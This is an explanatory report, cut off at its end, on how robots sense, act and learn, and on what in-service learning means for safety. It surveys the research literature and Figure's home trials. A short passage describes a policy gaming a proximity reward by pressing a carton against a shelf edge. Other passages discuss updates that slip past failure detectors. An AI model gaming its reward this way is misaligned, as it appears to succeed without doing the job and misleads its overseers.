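# Whether AI systems can learn from their physical environment, and what that changes for safety

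## How robots sense, act and are trained

A robot measures its physical surroundings and acts on them, with a computer choosing each movement. Examples include warehouse arms, humanoids, drones and self-driving cars. In many robots, the computer now chooses movements using a neural network trained on recorded or simulated experience. The field is often called physical AI. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it by feedback, meaning that the system senses a physical state, intervenes in it, and uses the outcome to guide the next intervention.

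Mistakes in the physical world, such as a chemical spill, are hard to undo, whereas a researcher can restart a simulation from a saved state. Much of what a machine could learn from its surroundings comes from things going wrong, so whether it can learn from them is partly a question about safety.

### One carton, from camera to shelf

A robot arm might, for example, have to lift a carton off a table and put it on a shelf. The arm has several sensors, which are devices that turn physical quantities into numbers a computer can use: a camera above the table, encoders that measure the angle of each joint, and perhaps a force gauge in the wrist. A worker types in "put the carton on the top shelf", and the camera takes a picture. The picture, the joint angles and the instruction then go to the policy, the part of the system that turns what it senses into its next action.

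The policy in this example is a neural network. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. If the weights don't change, the same input produces the same action or, in models with an element of chance, the same probabilities of each action.

The model outputs a short list of numbers. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that use seven numbers for each action. Six give how far the gripper should shift and turn, and the last opens or closes it. A simpler controller converts these into motor commands on a scale of milliseconds. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes this cycle for an early Google model. Each round moved the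 arm a few inches, so even carrying a drink can across a counter might take dozens of rounds.

Most current policies produce a chunk, a run of several actions that the arm carries out before the policy receives another picture. Chunks make the motion smoother and let a large network run less often. But during a chunk the arm is acting on an old picture, so if somebody slides the carton aside, the arm keeps reaching for where it used to be.

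An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends in success when the carton stands on the shelf, in failure when the carton falls, or in a timeout. A person or an automated system has to check which of these happened, because the arm can complete its whole planned movement with the carton still on the table. This check becomes important once the robot is meant to learn from its own attempts.

### Copying people, and trying things out

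Engineers set the weights in two main ways. One is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce what an expert did. Typically, a person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and its movements. Each moment of the recording is a training example. As Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), the model receives what the robot sensed at that moment and predicts the next action, for example as a set of joint angles. The training program compares the prediction with what the person actually did and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Researchers call this basic form of imitation learning behavioural cloning.

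Learning from demonstrations has two advantages, according to *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robotics library: nobody has to express the goal as a formula, and the robot does not have to find out what works by trial and error. The drawback is that demonstrations are laborious to record. Each one requires a robot and a person, and the person usually cannot feel what the gripper is touching. Lee reports that workers steered 13 robots over 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations for the Google model.

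Small errors can also compound, and more recordings of the same kind do little to fix this. Suppose the arm ends up two centimetres to the left of any path that a demonstrator took. The next picture differs slightly from the training pictures, so the next action is a slightly worse guess, which moves the arm further from the positions it was trained on. *Physical AI* attributes these errors to a mismatch between training, where the expert's actions determine which situations come up, and use, where the policy's own actions do. Smooth demonstrations contain few examples of getting back on course.

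Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, the training program scores what happened, and it then changes the weights so that actions with good consequences become more likely. The score is the reward, a number attached to each step: for the carton, 1 when it stands on the shelf and 0 at all other times. The aim is to find the policy π with the largest expected total, written

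J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed over the steps t = 0 to T.

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the ways an episode could go. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 now.

The value of a situation is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from then on if it follows a particular policy. An arm holding the carton firmly above the shelf has received no reward yet, but its situation has a high value, which would be low if the carton were slipping. Estimates of value let the training program credit a good grip before the episode ends.

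Choosing the reward is difficult. A single point for success is easy to verify but comes so rarely in a long task that the program has little to learn from. Points for partial progress come more often, but a policy can collect them without doing the job. If the designer rewards closeness to the shelf, for example, the policy can score well by pressing the carton against the shelf's edge until time runs out. *Physical AI* suggests an objective with separate terms for reaching the goal, progress, safety costs and energy. Engineers should record each term separately so that they can tell real improvement from exploitation of one measure. The monograph adds that a safety penalty in the reward cannot replace force limits or an emergency stop, since the penalty lowers the score for hitting someone but does not stop the arm.

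Trial and error on real hardware is slow, wears out parts and can hurt people, so robots often practice in simulation or start with a policy that is already competent from imitation learning.

Many of the robots in later sections run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces robot movements. Developers commonly start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on large collections of robot demonstrations, which *LA4VLA* (2026) describes as combining images and actions with an instruction. The web data adds knowledge that the robot recordings lack. In one test that Lee recounts, Google's researchers told a robot to move a can to Taylor Swift, and it carried the can to a photograph of the singer, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. However, web data lacks some of the physical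 information a robot needs. For example, a network can learn to identify a carton of eggs from web pictures, but not how hard a particular gripper may squeeze it.

### The fast loop and the slow loop

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two loops that run at very different speeds in such a robot. The fast loop lasts milliseconds to seconds. In it, the robot senses, acts and senses again while its policy stays the same. The slow loop lasts hours to months, and in it accumulated experience may change the robot itself. The paper writes the fast loop as aₜ = π_τ(xₜ), where xₜ is what the robot senses at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and π_τ is the current version of the policy. The step t advances many times a second, while τ changes only when a new version replaces the old one. Besides the policy, a new version may alter the robot's perception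 software, its memory, how it plans tasks, or its record of its own body, such as the calibration of its cameras and joints.

Much competent behaviour needs only the fast loop. When the carton starts to slip, a reflex in the controller can tighten the grip; when the shelf turns out to be full, the system can make another plan. *Physical AI* uses an illustrative calculation to show how much such corrections can help. A procedure of fifty independent steps, each with a 98% chance of success, succeeds as a whole only about 36% of the time. If the robot detects nine in ten of its failed steps, and one further attempt repairs four in five of those, the figure rises to about 76%. Real steps are rarely independent, since one bad calibration can spoil them all, so a real robot might gain less. The corrections in this example don't change any weights, so the arm would start the next morning with the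 same 2% chance of failing at each step.

The division is less clear in practice. A robot may estimate how heavy a carton is while lifting it and adjust to it, or keep notes on a previous attempt, without any change to its model's weights. Whether that counts as learning depends on how learning is defined.

Most robots in use have no slow loop of their own. Nguyen and colleagues, writing about humanoids, say that developers typically train the models beforehand and freeze them at deployment, and that most existing robots discard much of the experience they gather. A manufacturer can still supply a slow loop from outside by collecting recordings, training a new version elsewhere and installing it. There is also a sound reason to freeze the models: test results apply to a particular combination of weights, controller settings, calibration and firmware, and changing any of these can invalidate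 the results.

### When conditions no longer match the training

A frozen policy is a problem because the world around it keeps changing. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. For a chatbot, that might mean new slang or a new subject. A robot faces those changes and physical ones too. Its operator may move it to another warehouse, or a supplier may change the carton. The rubber pads on the gripper wear smooth, a bolt loosens and the camera tilts, a motor behaves differently once it has warmed up, and a sensor's readings drift from the true value. A new worker may also want the cartons in a different order, or phrase instructions differently from the previous worker.

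Only some of these changes are visible in the camera image. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of invisible ones in simulation, using a policy that succeeded in 98% of episodes under normal conditions. Making the arm's controller three times as stiff cut this to 15%, and a downward load of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of three litres of water, cut it to 9%. The first image of the episode was the same in every case, so the policy sent out its first chunk with no information about the change. Training under deliberately varied conditions did not solve the problem, because the resulting policy did worse than the original on kinds of change missing from that training. Tripling the stiffness is a stress test, and ordinary wear would presumably do less harm, but the size of the drop suggests that camera images are not enough to judge a robot's condition.

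The environment can also change while a robot is partway through a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen current policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes. Both episodes in a pair used the same actions until the gripper came close to its target or destination. Then, in one of them, the object moved, the camera shifted, the lighting changed or an obstacle appeared. These changes lowered every policy's success rate, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The best performer fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, and it failed in about a fifth of the episodes that it had completed undisturbed. Moving the object or the camera generally lowered success the most, and changing the lighting usually had a much smaller effect. The gap remained at every image-update rate tested, so outdated images are only part of the explanation.

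More training is the right response to only some of these shifts. An unfamiliar type of carton may need new demonstrations, but a loose camera mount needs tightening and the camera needs recalibrating. *Physical AI* warns that retraining after every deviation risks teaching the network to compensate for deteriorating hardware, which would hide the fault until it got worse.

Developers also can't expect to collect data on every situation in advance. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that everyday environments are so varied and changeable that any deployed system will eventually encounter something that causes it to make a mistake, however large its training set. The paper's argument doesn't include an estimate of how often this will happen, but it is hard to see what would refute it.

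After our arm drops a carton because its pads are worn, it might adjust its grip for the rest of the shift or carry on exactly as before. We first need to establish how far machines in service learn from what they sense. The arm might change its own weights overnight, or the manufacturer might retrain the model months later and send out a new version. These two routes differ in who can check the change before the arm acts on it. The drop may also have been a rare event that the arm had never met before and may not meet again for years. It is unclear what a machine can learn from a single example, or whether it will learn the right lesson.

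## Which machines learn from what they sense

Robot makers use the words "learn" and "adapt" for several different things. *Helix*, an announcement from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, says that people can specify new skills "on the fly with language". A spoken instruction is an input, like a camera image, and it changes what the robot does next without changing the robot's weights. A vacuum cleaner that remembers where the stairs are changes more, because it stores new information, and a robot arm that retrains itself overnight changes more still, because its weights are updated.

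### Five grades of response

Suppose a machine chooses each action by the rule

aₜ = π_w(xₜ, zₜ, m).

Here xₜ is the current sensor readings, zₜ is what the machine has worked out so far in this run, m is what it has saved from earlier runs, and w is its weights or, in a simpler machine, its controller settings. The grades differ in which of these the machine uses or changes.

1. Sensing. The machine responds to the current reading xₜ and nothing else, so the same reading always gets the same response.
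2. Estimating a hidden quantity. The machine combines several readings to work out something that no sensor measures directly, such as the mass of a carton from the effort its motors need to lift it. The estimate becomes part of zₜ. It need not affect behaviour, since the machine might only display it.
3. Adapting within a run. The machine uses zₜ to respond to a reading differently from how it would have responded earlier in the run. An arm that has found a carton to be heavy grips harder. At the end of the run zₜ returns to its starting value.
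4. Keeping a memory. The machine saves something in m, and the next run starts with it. The rule for choosing actions stays the same but has more to consult.
5. Changing the model. The machine, or somebody working on it, alters w. Given the same readings, estimates and memory, it now acts differently.

Adapting within a run and keeping a memory are both forms of fixed-weight adaptation, because the trained weights don't change. Online updating changes the weights or controller settings while the machine is in service. Offline retraining means training a new version elsewhere from recorded experience.

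The grades differ in how much the machine has to understand about a mistake, and do not rank machines by skill. *Physical AI* uses the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, or the motion may have come too late. A second attempt can succeed without anyone knowing which of these was the cause, but a lasting change based on the wrong explanation carries the error into every later run.

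### Which changes count

A change in behaviour is a weak test of learning, and researchers have proposed stricter ones. Nguyen and colleagues count an update to a humanoid robot as self-evolution only if it meets three criteria. It must be driven by experience, meaning that it comes from the robot's own attempts, data the robot generated or human feedback, and that it addresses a specific limit on what the robot can do. It must be persistent, meaning that it makes a lasting change to the robot and doesn't only alter its behaviour at that moment. It must also be autonomous, meaning that the robot has some way of starting the exploration, reflection or reconfiguration itself, even if it also uses data that people collected beforehand.

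The paper also distinguishes active self-evolution, which the robot initiates, from passive self-evolution, which only outside data and control can trigger. The passive kind fits poorly with the criterion of autonomy, and a strict reading rules it out, because a robot that changes only when an engineer sends it a new dataset has not initiated the change.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, use a related condition, which they call inheritance. They describe a robot after k rounds of work and improvement as a generation,

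Sₖ = (Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ, Dₖ).

Θ stands for the weights of the robot's learned models. H is the harness, meaning everything else it uses to carry out a task, such as its memory, stored skills and controller code. Φ is the improvement procedure, which proposes changes and decides which of them to keep, and D is the store of experience. In each round the robot works and adds to D, and the procedure then produces the next generation:

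(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁).

If the procedure keeps a change based on the evidence in D, and the change lasts beyond the episode in which it arose, later versions inherit it until another update replaces it. A robot that replans halfway through a task does not meet these conditions, however good the new plan is, because the plan's effect ends with the episode.

A robot can inherit a change without getting better. Zhou and colleagues add three requirements for what they call physical self-improvement. No human may write the changes. The changes must depend on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or in a physics simulator. The final version must also beat the first on tests that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or alter.

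### From thermostat to robotaxi

A plain thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the dial setting and off when it is warmer. After ten winters it responds to 17 degrees exactly as it did on its first day. It senses the temperature but does not learn from it by either test.

A thermostat that learns a household's schedule records when people turn the heating up and down, and eventually makes those changes on its own. It uses the same switching rule as a plain thermostat but now consults a saved timetable, so this is memory. It meets all three of Nguyen and colleagues' criteria, since the timetable comes from experience, lasts from week to week, and doesn't need anyone to ask for it. The timetable may still not improve the heating, because if guests stay for two weeks, the thermostat can learn their hours and then heat an empty house after they leave.

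A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat estimates where it is and where the walls are, and uses those estimates to steer. If it saves the map, it starts the next run with it. The cleaner has then learned the layout of the flat, but its rules for getting round a chair leg or covering a room haven't changed. Its owner can undo all of this learning by deleting the map.

An insulin pump that adjusts its dosing to the wearer is harder to classify. Every few minutes, the pump takes a glucose reading, estimates how much of the earlier insulin is still active in the body, and sets the next dose. A fixed formula can do all of this, and a pump that does only this fails the persistence test. A more adaptive pump also uses data from recent days to recalculate how much insulin the wearer generally needs, and this number scales every later dose. The number is better classed as a controller setting than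 as memory, because updating it changes the dose the pump gives for the same glucose reading and the same active insulin. The adaptive pump is therefore better classed as a system that updates its model online, which it does on the wearer's body and without a neural network.

A robotaxi that sends its logs to its maker drives the same way until it receives a new version, so the car itself does not learn from them. If the maker's engineers select recordings, train a new model and install it on every car, that is offline retraining. It is also fleet learning, because many cars' experience goes into one model. The car alone does not meet the autonomy criterion. Zhou and colleagues would count the maker's training servers as part of the system if the improvement procedure uses them and they write the results back. On that view, the learner is the whole operation, and it learns autonomously only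 if software decides which changes to keep.

### Whether a change has to last

Both sets of criteria depend on persistence, which can seem like the wrong test for safety because a change that lasts ten seconds can hurt someone. For example, a robot arm might wrongly estimate that a carton is heavy and push harder while a worker's hand is behind it. Discarding the estimate at the end of the episode would not undo the injury. Zhou and colleagues give this objection some support by pointing out that a policy which is safe after training may still cause harm while it gathers experience, and that physical risk accumulates even in trials of updates that the robot ends up rejecting. A list of inherited changes would not show these harms and risks.

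Only lasting changes undermine earlier tests. If a robot arm starts every episode in the same state, testers can run it through a thousand episodes, and those tests include how it adapts within each one. Episodes at the customer's site begin from that same state. After a lasting change, the arm in use differs from the one that was tested. Zhou and colleagues explain that an update can alter which situations the robot gets into and how it estimates hazards. An update can also alter the internal signals that a failure detector relies on, so a detector that worked with the old version may miss failures in the new one.

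Whether a learned change persists helps to establish whether old test results still apply, but it isn't the only factor. Zhou and colleagues treat drift in the environment as a separate reason to reassess a robot, and test results for a machine with frozen weights can stop applying when the floor becomes slippery. An estimate that lasts "until the end of the run" is also effectively persistent if nobody restarts the machine for three months. The harm a change could do depends on things like the force and speed available to the machine while the change lasts, and needs a separate check.

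### A humanoid in thirty unfamiliar homes

A household humanoid could reach any of the five grades, depending on how its maker built it. In September 2026 Figure published trials of a new neural network, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that its robot had never entered. The robot had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot completed 56% of trials, against 9% with a model trained without Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials.

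*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, from the Chinese company Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), describes the strict scoring. The robot got credit for tidying a living room only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial also counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety even once. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the task-specific training data.

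Figure had trained the network in two stages. It first trained the network from random weights on Index, in which none of the three tasks made up more than 1.90% of the data. It then trained the network for each task on recordings from places other than the test homes. The comparison model skipped the Index stage but had the same architecture, task data and training settings, so the gap between 9% and 56% measures what the Index stage contributed.

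The robot did all of that learning before it entered any of the homes. For each task, Figure used the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, in every home and did not tune it to any of them. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company was "doing tasks without any new training". Researchers call this zero-shot generalisation, meaning success under conditions absent from the training data, with no further training. Here, the homes and the objects were new, but the robot had already trained on making other beds.

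In Figure's trials, 183 attempts failed, and none changed the weights for the next attempt. An experiment on learning in the home might instead compare a robot's first day in one home with its tenth, then delete whatever the robot had stored and check whether any improvement disappeared.

The robot corrected itself during trials. While tidying, it missed its grasp on the last item and tried again from a different angle, in a video described by 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). 腾讯科技 reports that it also changed its stance, or walked round to the far side of a bed, when something went wrong. The robot need not have learned from its mistakes, or even adapted within a run, to do this. After the missed grasp, the camera still showed an object on the floor, and a policy that reacts only to the current picture would reach for it again. Figure credits this ability to recover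 largely to the Index training.

The previous model, Helix 02, was trained on data from the places where it would work. Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate with half as much task-specific data, none of which came from the homes where it was tested. Figure has made its robot more useful in a new home by reducing how much has to be learned there.

### Why makers freeze their models

Most robots at work face less variety than this. Salvador cites an industry count of five million industrial robots operating in 2025, including both conventional machines and those with recent AI models. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot models, says that most commercial robots operate in tightly controlled places such as factories and warehouses. The objects and their locations there are fixed in advance, so even a robot that generalises weakly can be very successful.

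BMW's trial of an earlier Figure humanoid is an example. According to Salvador, the robot spent ten months of 2025 at the carmaker's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 operating hours. BMW also adapted the workplace to the robot, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage, according to the company's account.

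Home robots can't rely on that, so 1X, one of Figure's rivals, plans to have people help its robots. The company is selling its $20,000 NEO humanoid by pre-order, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026. NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. If 1X trains later versions on those sessions, that will be offline retraining, and the robot in the house will still depend on the company to learn.

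Cost gives makers a reason to train robots centrally. According to Figure, teaching a robot one new behaviour takes either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations, and both are prohibitively expensive given the variety of homes. 腾讯科技 observes that if a robot had to learn each home separately, every home could become its own data-collection and training project. A company can instead spread the cost of a shared dataset over all its customers. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a plan to record people doing tasks in buildings owned by the investment company Brookfield, whose holdings include more than 100,000 homes. Figure has also trained four models on successively larger portions of the Index dataset, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. 腾讯科技 reports that the error in predicting the robot's next action fell by a predictable amount with each doubling of the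 data, so the company can roughly estimate how much more data would reduce the error.

Using one frozen model also makes sense for a fleet of robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the network that keeps the robot balanced and coordinates its body, sending commands to the joints a thousand times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments with deliberately varied conditions, so that it would transfer directly to real robots across the fleet. If every robot then retrained its own copy, each would have a different controller, and a fault in one would be weaker evidence about the others. Freezing the model makes test results easier to interpret as well. If Helix 2.5 had changed between homes, the 56% would be an average over several different policies, and the last of them might be much better or worse than that average.

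Researchers have a more formal account of what an update can cost. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a humanoid should maximise

V = E[ Σ_τ γ^τ ( Σₜ uₜ − ρ₁D − ρ₂R ) ].

Here uₜ is the useful work done at step t, and γ discounts later versions τ of the robot. D penalizes changing the policy or body faster than anyone can verify the changes, and R penalizes losing skills the robot already had. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ set how much each penalty matters. Every version must stay within a set of safe states. Both penalties are zero for a frozen robot, since nothing changes from one version to the next, but distribution shift can still reduce its useful work.

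Zhou and colleagues warn that if a robot wrongly records a failure as a success, its improvement procedure can accept a harmful change. *Physical AI* therefore requires new weights to be validated before release, and treats activating them on a robot as a separate step. Nguyen and colleagues find that changes after deployment increasingly go into small, reversible modules while the main weights stay fixed, which is a compromise between freezing the whole system and retraining it.

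### The L0 to L5 scale

Zhou and colleagues grade robots by what they change for themselves and by how widely the benefit extends.

| Level | What the robot changes and keeps by itself | Where it improves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nowhere |
| L1 | Its weights or harness | The same task |
| L2 | Its weights or harness, and its improvement procedure | The same task |
| L3 | Its weights or harness | Other tasks too |
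| L4 | Its weights or harness, and its improvement procedure | Other tasks too |
| L5 | As L4, with independent evidence that each revised procedure improves the robot more effectively than the one before | Other tasks too |

Two tasks are different if they need different sequences of skills. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, because the robot grasps a cup in both. Taking a cup from inside a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot also has to open the door. Zhou and colleagues examined how seven systems were tested and found that the tests of five did not establish improvement across tasks. One of the five, Eureka, optimised a reward for each of 29 tasks but tested each resulting policy only on the task it came from. ASPIRE did show improvement across tasks. It built a library of skills on short simulated tasks, then used the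 library on longer ones that it had not practised.

L0 includes robots that adjust only within a run, such as Figure's humanoid in the 30 homes. It also includes any robot whose lasting changes depend on people intervening or labelling data, such as an arm that updates its weights all day under human correction. The learning thermostat is at L0 too, because its timetable depends on people turning the dial. The vacuum cleaner could reach L1 if independent tests showed that it cleans the same flat better with its saved map. The scale measures autonomy in learning, so a safety inspector should not assume that a machine at L0 has stayed the same since its last test.

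The order of the middle levels is also debatable. A robot at L2, unlike one at L3, can rewrite its own improvement procedure, so L2 may be harder to oversee despite being the lower level. Zhou and colleagues themselves cite a warning against combining independent dimensions into a single scale.

L5 corresponds to recursive self-improvement, in which a robot improves its own procedure for improving. A rising success rate doesn't show this on its own, because a later version may simply have learned from more data. The old and revised procedures have to start from the same robot, with the same experience and budget. Suppose the old procedure raises an arm's success rate from 60% to 70%, and the revised one raises it from 60% to 78%. The extra eight points would be evidence of a better procedure if the gain also appeared on other tasks and the next revision did better again.

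Zhou and colleagues find no robot in the literature they survey that demonstrates recursive self-improvement from physical experience. Few systems of any kind revise their own improvement procedure, and researchers have shown that the revision helps in even fewer. Most benchmarks for recursive self-improvement are digital. To test it on real hardware, researchers would have to return a robot to the same starting point for each procedure they compare, then run enough trials to tell a better procedure from a lucky one.

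## Adapting to surroundings without changing the weights

A neural network with fixed weights can still change its behavior within moments of entering a new place if its input includes the recent past. For example, a heavy carton and a light one may look the same to a robot's camera, but lifting them produces different records of motor commands and joint movements over half a second. A network that receives those records can make the arm grip the heavy carton harder. It learns how to tell the cartons apart and how to handle each kind entirely during training.

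### A walking robot on an oily sheet

The best-known example is a method for walking robots called Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) tested it on Unitree's A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. Their controller received the angles and speeds of the robot's twelve motorised joints, the tilt of its body, and whether each foot was touching the ground. It did not use a camera.

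They trained the system in simulation, in two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning produced a walking policy with access to facts that the real robot cannot sense directly: seventeen numbers for friction, the size and position of the load, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. A network μ compressed these into a summary of eight numbers, z, which the policy π used to choose each action:

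zₜ = μ(eₜ), aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ).

Here e stands for the hidden facts, x for the sensor readings and a for the target angles of the joints. The second phase trained another network, φ, to estimate the summary from the last 50 readings and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁; aₜ₋₅₀, …, aₜ₋₁).

The simulator can compute the true z, so φ only had to be trained to reduce the squared difference between its estimate ẑ and z. During this phase, the simulated robot walked using φ's estimates, including the bad early ones. If it had used the true values, φ would have been trained only on smooth walking and might have failed the first time the robot stumbled.

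The estimate is possible because the gap between the movement a robot commands and the movement it makes depends on the ground and the load. Suppose the robot steps from a dry floor onto oil. The policy sends its usual command, but the foot slides and the leg misses its commanded position. At first the policy is still using the estimate for firm ground. φ recalculates the estimate ten times a second, and the estimate shifts as the half-second window includes more of the slipping. The policy, which sets new joint targets a hundred times a second, then responds to the same posture with a different step.

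Kumar and colleagues tested this on an oiled plastic sheet, with plastic covering the robot's feet, and the robot succeeded in 90% of runs. In one plotted run, the robot began slipping after about two seconds, which upset its gait, and the estimate changed in response. The robot then roughly recovered its old rhythm, with slightly more torque at the knee. The estimate stayed at its new level, which was correct because the floor was still slippery.

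In indoor tests of five trials each, the robot crossed a memory-foam mattress every time and stepped off a 15-centimetre ledge in 80% of trials. It carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although it had trained with at most 6. With the adaptation switched off, it mostly stayed upright under loads above 8 kilograms but didn't move forward. These indoor figures are rough, because one failure in five trials changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Outdoors, the robot never failed on sand or mud, and it succeeded in 70% of trials on the steps of a hiking trail.

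The simulated comparison is more solid, with 1,000 episodes for each of three separately trained policies. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, against 52.1% with adaptation switched off. A policy trained to cope with the same range of conditions without estimating them reached 62.4%. One that received the true summary reached 76.2%, so estimating the hidden facts gave most of the benefit of knowing them.

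A version that estimated the physical quantities scored only 56.5%. Different combinations of friction, load and motor strength can have the same effect on movement, and the policy needs only enough information to respond. None of the eight numbers has to correspond to friction or weight, so an inspector has no simple way to check the estimate against a measurement.

### Damaged and unfamiliar bodies

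RMA was trained on one model of robot and had a memory of half a second. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended both the range of robots and the length of the memory. The team, at the robotics company Skild AI, trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots, with two legs or four, and with or without wheels. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has no separate estimator. It uses a record of its own recent readings and actions, which can reach back about 18 seconds in a six-layer version.

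The record also carries over from one attempt to the next. Training scored the policy on its total reward over several attempts, so an early fall could increase that total if it helped the policy walk better afterwards.

The team tested LocoFormer on ten simulated versions of real robots, none of which it had trained on, in 1,000 environments each. The score, from 0 to 1, measured progress towards a randomly chosen goal. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 straight away and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of policies trained for each robot. A policy that received a description of each body but had a short memory averaged 0.78. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, practice raised LocoFormer's score from 0.87 to 0.96.

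The trials on real robots are more dramatic, but they are demonstrations, and the paper gives no trial counts. When the researchers locked one knee of a walking Unitree Go2, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs within two or three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely and moving forward. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. The policy could also drop an adaptation. A wheeled Go2 began walking when the researchers locked its wheels and went back to rolling when they unlocked them.

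Pathak, who also worked on RMA, is Skild AI's chief executive. In 2026 the company applied the same idea in S1, a model for handling objects. NVIDIA reports that S1 can take a video of a task as input and carry out the task without updating its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Skild AI now argues that making it possible is the main purpose of training a robot model on broad data.

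### RoboTTT, where some weights do change

RoboTTT, from the chip company NVIDIA and its university partners, is harder to place. "TTT" stands for test-time training, which means training that continues while a model is in use. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, started from GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model that considers only the current moment, and added sixteen layers to it. Each added layer contains a small network f whose weights W, the fast weights, change at every timestep:

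Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ ‖f(Kₜ) − Vₜ‖².

Kₜ and Vₜ are two encodings of the robot's current situation, and η sets the size of the update. The update adjusts f to predict Vₜ from Kₜ slightly better. The layer then feeds a third encoding, Qₜ, into f, and the output influences the next action. The update uses no reward and doesn't check whether the task is going well. All the other weights, called slow weights, stay frozen, and every run starts from the same initial fast weights, which were set in training.

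RoboTTT changes weights during a run by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. The researchers compared it with the original GR00T, a version of GR00T that also received one past frame, and GDN, which has a running memory but does no gradient descent during use. They counted complete successes on three toy-assembly tasks with a two-armed robot.

| Model | Toy car | Circuit | Gear robot |
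|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T with one past frame | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GDN | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

The gear robot takes about five minutes and ten stages to build. Counting partial credit, RoboTTT averaged 79% across the tasks, compared with 56% for GDN and 42% for the original GR00T. RoboTTT also assembled new circuits in 6 of 10 trials after being given one video of a person building each one, while GDN failed all ten. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that the work was one of six finalists for the best paper awards at November's Conference on Robot Learning.

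When its drill missed a screw on the toy car, RoboTTT raised the arm, realigned it and tried again, whereas the other models went on to the next stage as if they had tightened the screw. RoboTTT learned much of this from 100 recorded runs in which a person stepped in after mistakes. The researchers trained the model to reproduce only the person's corrections, with the robot's own mistakes left in as context. This raised RoboTTT's score on the toy car by 36%. GDN gained 29% from the same procedure, so a robot can learn to recover from its errors this way without changing any weights as it works.

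Other research makes the fast weights look even more like memory. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies*, write them into their equations as a memory state that the policy carries from step to step and resets at the start of each episode. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, proved that a broad class of these layers can be rewritten as

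oₜ = q̂ₜ (S₀ + Σᵢ k̂ᵢᵀ v̂ᵢ).

The output o comes from a fixed starting matrix S₀ plus one term for each past input i. Linear attention, an established way for a network to summarise its history, has the same form. The proof requires the small network's last layer to be linear, with no added constant.

The same researchers also retrained several models from scratch with the sign of the update reversed, so that every step made f worse at its prediction task. The models did about as well as before at language modelling and image tasks. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layers work by getting better at predicting V, though the researchers did not test robots. Conversely, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) presents evidence that transformers with fixed weights, trained on simple regression problems, carry out steps of gradient descent as they process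 their input.

Whether a change survives a reset therefore matters more than whether engineers call the changing number a weight. In the notation used for the grades of learning, the fast weights are part of zₜ, which holds what the machine has worked out in this run, and the slow weights and starting values are part of w. RoboTTT, as tested, is a case of fixed-weight adaptation. If an operator saved the fast weights at the end of a shift and loaded them the next morning, the same arithmetic would produce a lasting change.

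### What Zeva's 73% measures

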